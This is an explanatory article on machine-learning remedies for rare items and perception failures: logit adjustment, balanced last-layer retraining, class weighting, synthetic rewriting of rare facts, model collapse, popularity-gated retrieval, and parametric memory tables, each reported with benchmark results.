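In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the model that scored 92.4%. Small errors add up quickly under this standard, since a model with 97% accuracy on each answer would get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. The 100% in the second row shows that the best models could do the tasks, but not consistently.

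These figures don't measure how often the models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions for which a wrong answer would seem absurd.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Other tests from November 2026 also suggest that models struggle with perception. Models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *TuringSpace* (2026), models had to solve spatial puzzles by clicking and dragging on a screen. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. The researchers attributed 57% of all failures to perception, 36% to reasoning and 7%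 to interacting with the screen. The most common single cause was misjudging depth.

People find most of these questions easy, so human difficulty can't explain the failures. Clumsy control wasn't the main cause in *TuringSpace* either, because the models' clicks and drags landed on their intended targets. Poor perception and the rarity of similar training examples could both contribute. A model may misjudge depth because few captions in its training data mention how far away things are. If a model reports what is expected instead of what the picture shows, it also appears to have misread the picture, even if its encoder registered the difference. None of these three tests measured how often similar questions appeared in training, so they can't show how much rarity contributes. Researchers could test this by inserting visual tasks into training data at controlled frequencies, as was done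 with text tasks in OLMo.

Models can sometimes solve problems that were absent from their training data. Kelly and colleagues contrast the errors on their exam with recent results in mathematics, including AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. A model can't copy a new proof from its training data, but the steps can still draw on familiar mathematics. A proof checker can also reject a wrong attempt before anyone relies on it, whereas a model that counts coffee mugs in a single attempt has no such check.

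## What improves performance on rare items, and at what cost?

Errors on rare items have different causes and need different remedies. A bird classifier can mislabel a grebe because it is biased towards more common birds, such as ducks, or because it has seen too few grebes to recognise them. A language model can get a birthday wrong because it never stored the date or because it can't retrieve it. An optimiser such as Muon fits rare items sooner, and reasoning recovers some facts that a model has stored, but neither corrects the classifier's bias or provides more photographs of grebes.

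### Correcting the bet on common classes

Suppose 99% of the training photographs show ducks and 1% show grebes. A new photograph has features that are 20 times as common among grebes as among ducks. The odds are still 99 to 20 in favour of a duck, so a well-trained classifier gives "duck" a probability of 83%. "Duck" is the best answer if ducks also make up 99% of the photographs the classifier is used on, but if the two birds are equally common there, the best answer is "grebe", with a probability of 95%.

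Logit adjustment makes this correction. A logit is the score a network gives a class before it converts the scores into probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, choose the class with the highest value of

score of class y − τ × ln(frequency of class y in training)

where τ is usually 1. In the example, the duck's score starts 1.6 ahead. Subtracting ln 0.99 raises it by 0.01, while subtracting ln 0.01 raises the grebe's score by 4.6, so the grebe ends up 3.0 ahead. If the network's probabilities are accurate, this rule minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of all the classes. Networks are often overconfident, so their scores lie too far apart for the shift to change enough answers. Developers can then tune τ.

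The shift can also be applied during training, by adding τ times the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score when computing the loss. The network then predicts from the scores alone. On ImageNet-LT, whose classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images, adjusting a trained network lowered the balanced error from 53.1% to 49.7%, and training with the shift lowered it to 48.9%. On the species photographs of iNaturalist, adjusting a trained network lowered the error from 38.7% to 34.0%, and training with the shift lowered it to 33.6%.

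### Retraining only the last layer

Another approach is to show the network each class equally often. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested which parts of a network need this balanced training. They trained a network on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way, then kept its earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on balanced samples. The table gives percentage accuracy on a balanced test set.

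| Training | Classes with over 100 images | Classes with 20–100 images | Classes with under 20 images | All classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Balanced from the start | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary, then whole network retrained on balanced samples | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary, then only the last layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

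Retraining the last layer more than tripled accuracy on the rarest classes. The earlier layers had therefore already learned features that could distinguish many of these classes, but the last layer was biased towards the common ones. Retraining the whole network worked less well, perhaps because balanced sampling repeats a few rare images so often that the features start to fit those particular images.

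The effect of retraining on overall accuracy depends on how often each class comes up in use. If 90% of inputs belonged to the largest classes, 9% to the middle group and 1% to the smallest, the retrained network's overall accuracy would be about 60%, compared with 63% for the original.

Kang and colleagues also found a correction that needs no retraining. In their networks, common classes had larger weights in the last layer, which gave them higher scores. Shrinking the larger weights raised overall accuracy to 49.4%. But Menon and colleagues found that this pattern depends on the optimiser. In networks trained with Adam, common classes didn't have larger weights, so the method was ineffective.

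### When balancing goes wrong

Combining corrections for class imbalance can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) added balanced sampling to logit adjustment on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on rare classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about two points.

Subtracting the training frequencies may also be the wrong correction, because a network's bias towards common classes can differ from them. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the bias from the network's average predictions, which added between 0.2 and 1.7 points to the accuracy of existing methods on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that logit adjustment corrects for a known change in class frequencies, but not for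 an unknown one that continues after deployment.

Logit adjustment also assumes that the training examples of a class resemble the ones that come up later. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that a rare class may have too few examples for this to hold. If all five grebe photographs show winter plumage, raising the grebe's score won't teach the network what the bird looks like in summer.

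### Why class weights lose their effect

Class weights multiply the loss on each example, so that a mistake on a rare class adds more to the loss. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data.

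A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger. Suppose an example has weight w, its distance from the boundary between the classes is m, and the scores have grown by a factor of s. Its loss is then roughly

w × e^(−s × m) = e^(−(s × m − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as moving the example by (ln w)/s. For a weight of 256, ln w is about 5.5. The shift is 0.55 when s is 10, but only 0.0055 when s is 1,000. The final boundary depends almost entirely on where the nearest examples lie, and not on their weights. A fixed shift in the scores during training, as in logit adjustment, would fade in the same way if the scores grew without limit.

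This calculation describes a linear model, for which the result is proven. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended the theory to deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The same effect helps to explain why giving small groups extra weight failed to protect them in the large networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on photographs with misleading backgrounds.

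Example weights still matter when training stops early. Developers usually adapt the language model BERT to a task in three or four passes through the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect, because it limits how far the scores can grow, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. Discarding examples from one class changed the networks' predictions even after long training, because it removes some of the examples that determine the boundary. Large language models can't fit all their training text, so weights on rare documents should keep more of their effect during pretraining.

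### Restating rare facts

Balancing a language model's training data usually means adding text about rare subjects. Based on the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues measured, a model about a seventh of the size should be able to learn a fact if it is stated ten times as often. The added text takes up training time and capacity that the model could have used for something else. Making skills equally frequent in the data can also do harm, since training on some skills more often than others helped networks learn some multi-step tasks.

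Restating a fact in different words can also make it easier for a model to recall. In experiments from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one biography of each invented person. The models could recite the biographies, but after training on questions about half of the people, they correctly answered fewer than 10% of the questions about the other half. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose above 95%. Rewriting only some people's biographies also improved accuracy on questions about people who had just one, apparently because the models learned to attach facts to names. A developer may therefore not need to rewrite every rare document.

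In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang and colleagues took 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens in total, and had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about the people and things in them and how those people and things were related. Further training on this text raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 39% to 56%, with the model answering without access to the documents. Training on the original documents alone did not help. The method required about 350 tokens of new text for each original token, and any mistakes in the new text would also become training data.

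### Training on a model's own output

Synthetic text preserves rare facts only if the model generating it keeps producing them. In the earlier Zipf example, suppose a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample of 50,000 draws, and the next model trains on 50,000 draws from that model's output. A singleton has a 37% chance of being absent from the new data, and an absent item cannot return. After ten such rounds, about 84% of the original singletons are gone. An item that started with 100 copies has less than one chance in ten million of disappearing over the same ten rounds.

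Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of loss in 2024, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before, and the models became worse at predicting real text. They showed that information about the tail disappears first. Keeping a tenth of the original data in every round greatly reduced the damage. Common ways of generating text can speed up the loss because they exclude improbable tokens. Badhe and colleagues point out that these tokens often include the correct answer to a question about a rare fact.

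The outcome also depends on whether new data replaces the old. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors kept growing when each round's output replaced the previous data, but levelled off when they added it to the original data and all earlier output. In the Zipf example, an item in the original sample can't disappear if the sample stays in the training data. However, synthetic draws from that sample add nothing about the items it lacks.

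### Looking up the answer

A model doesn't have to store a rare fact if a search system can retrieve it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects whose popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, varies widely. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 scored 19% from memory, only slightly more than the 15% scored by a 6-billion-parameter model. A 2.7-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-3 on these questions when a search system gave it one paragraph from Wikipedia.

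Retrieval can also spoil answers that a model would have got right. Across all of PopQA, GPT-3's results with and without the retrieved paragraph were:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 7 points, but using it only on the questions where it helped would have raised accuracy by 17. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer, but in only 14% of the cases where it made a right answer wrong. Most of the harm was on questions about popular subjects, because GPT-3 could already answer many of those correctly without retrieval, so a misleading paragraph had more right answers to change.

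Mallen and colleagues therefore used retrieval only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Skipping retrieval for popular subjects also halved the cost of running GPT-3, because reading retrieved text takes extra computation. Small models gained little because they could answer too few questions without retrieval.

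Search engines and models have improved since then. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o correctly answered 90% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with web search and 38% without it. However, the test's writers had to find each answer online, so the result is weak evidence of how much search helps with facts that are hard to find or unpublished.

### Keeping rare knowledge in a separate memory

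Retrieval stores knowledge as text, but the memory bank in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, by researchers at Apple, stores it in parameters. The system sorts 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 clusters, divides each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each cluster has its own block of parameters. For each question, the system finds the closest clusters and adds their blocks to the model's feed-forward layers.

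One test measured recall of the atomic numbers of chemical elements. On the 20% of elements that are rarest in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 17%. With memory blocks that added about 10% to the parameters in use, it scored 83%. This comparison covers only about 24 elements, and the model with memory blocks had also trained on more text. Across seven tests of specific knowledge, the memory blocks raised accuracy from 49.7% to 54.9%. A control model that used the same general-purpose block for every question scored 51.3%, so about 3.6 of the 5.2 points came from choosing relevant blocks.

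The memory also did better than simple retrieval. In a separate comparison on the same kinds of tests, the model scored 46.9% alone, 49.2% with text from Wikipedia and 52.4% with the memory. Retrieving text from the training data didn't help, probably because much of that text was of poor quality. Combining Wikipedia with the memory worked best in a smaller model. Generating 40 tokens took about 5% longer with the memory, but the full memory bank held 21 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the model.

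Engram, designed by DeepSeek and Peking University, looks up short phrases instead of topics (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). It uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in a large table, and a gate then reduces the influence of any entry that doesn't fit the context. An ordinary transformer may need several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one person, but a table can link the phrase to stored information almost at once.

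The experiment compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both used a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. The Engram model had fewer of these blocks, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for its table. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | No table | Table, same total size | Larger table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
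| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (including many rare subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |

Engram improved reasoning more than recall, and on PopQA it made almost no difference at equal size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Engram's table handles fixed phrases, which frees more of the network for other work. The table may not solve the problem of rare facts, because the entry for a rare phrase still gets few updates and different phrases can share an entry.

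With the table switched off after training, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its accuracy on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model therefore relied on the table for facts, but this doesn't mean that the table had let it learn more of them. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory slowed text generation by at most 2.8%. Phrase frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so a system could keep the common entries in fast memory and the rest on slower disks.

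### Privacy and missing examples

Repeating a rare document to help a model learn it also makes the model more likely to recite it, which is a problem if the document is about a private person. Privacy methods reduce this risk, but they also discard rare, valid examples along with memorised noise, as Li and colleagues note.

Separate storage gives developers more control, since they can delete a document from a search index or withhold a block of parameters. When the Apple researchers blocked the most relevant sixteenth of a memory bank, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. They call this result preliminary, and it doesn't show that blocking would remove all trace of a private document, because the rest of the model may have learned from it too.

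Reweighting cannot add new examples. A class with no training examples has a frequency of zero, so logit adjustment would have to subtract the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. If a class has five photographs, balanced sampling only shows the network those five more often.

Collecting more data at random reduces the missing mass slowly. In the Zipf example, another 50,000 draws would reduce it from 17% to about 12%. Adding one example of each of the 37,300 missing items would reduce it to zero with fewer new examples, but only if someone could list those items.
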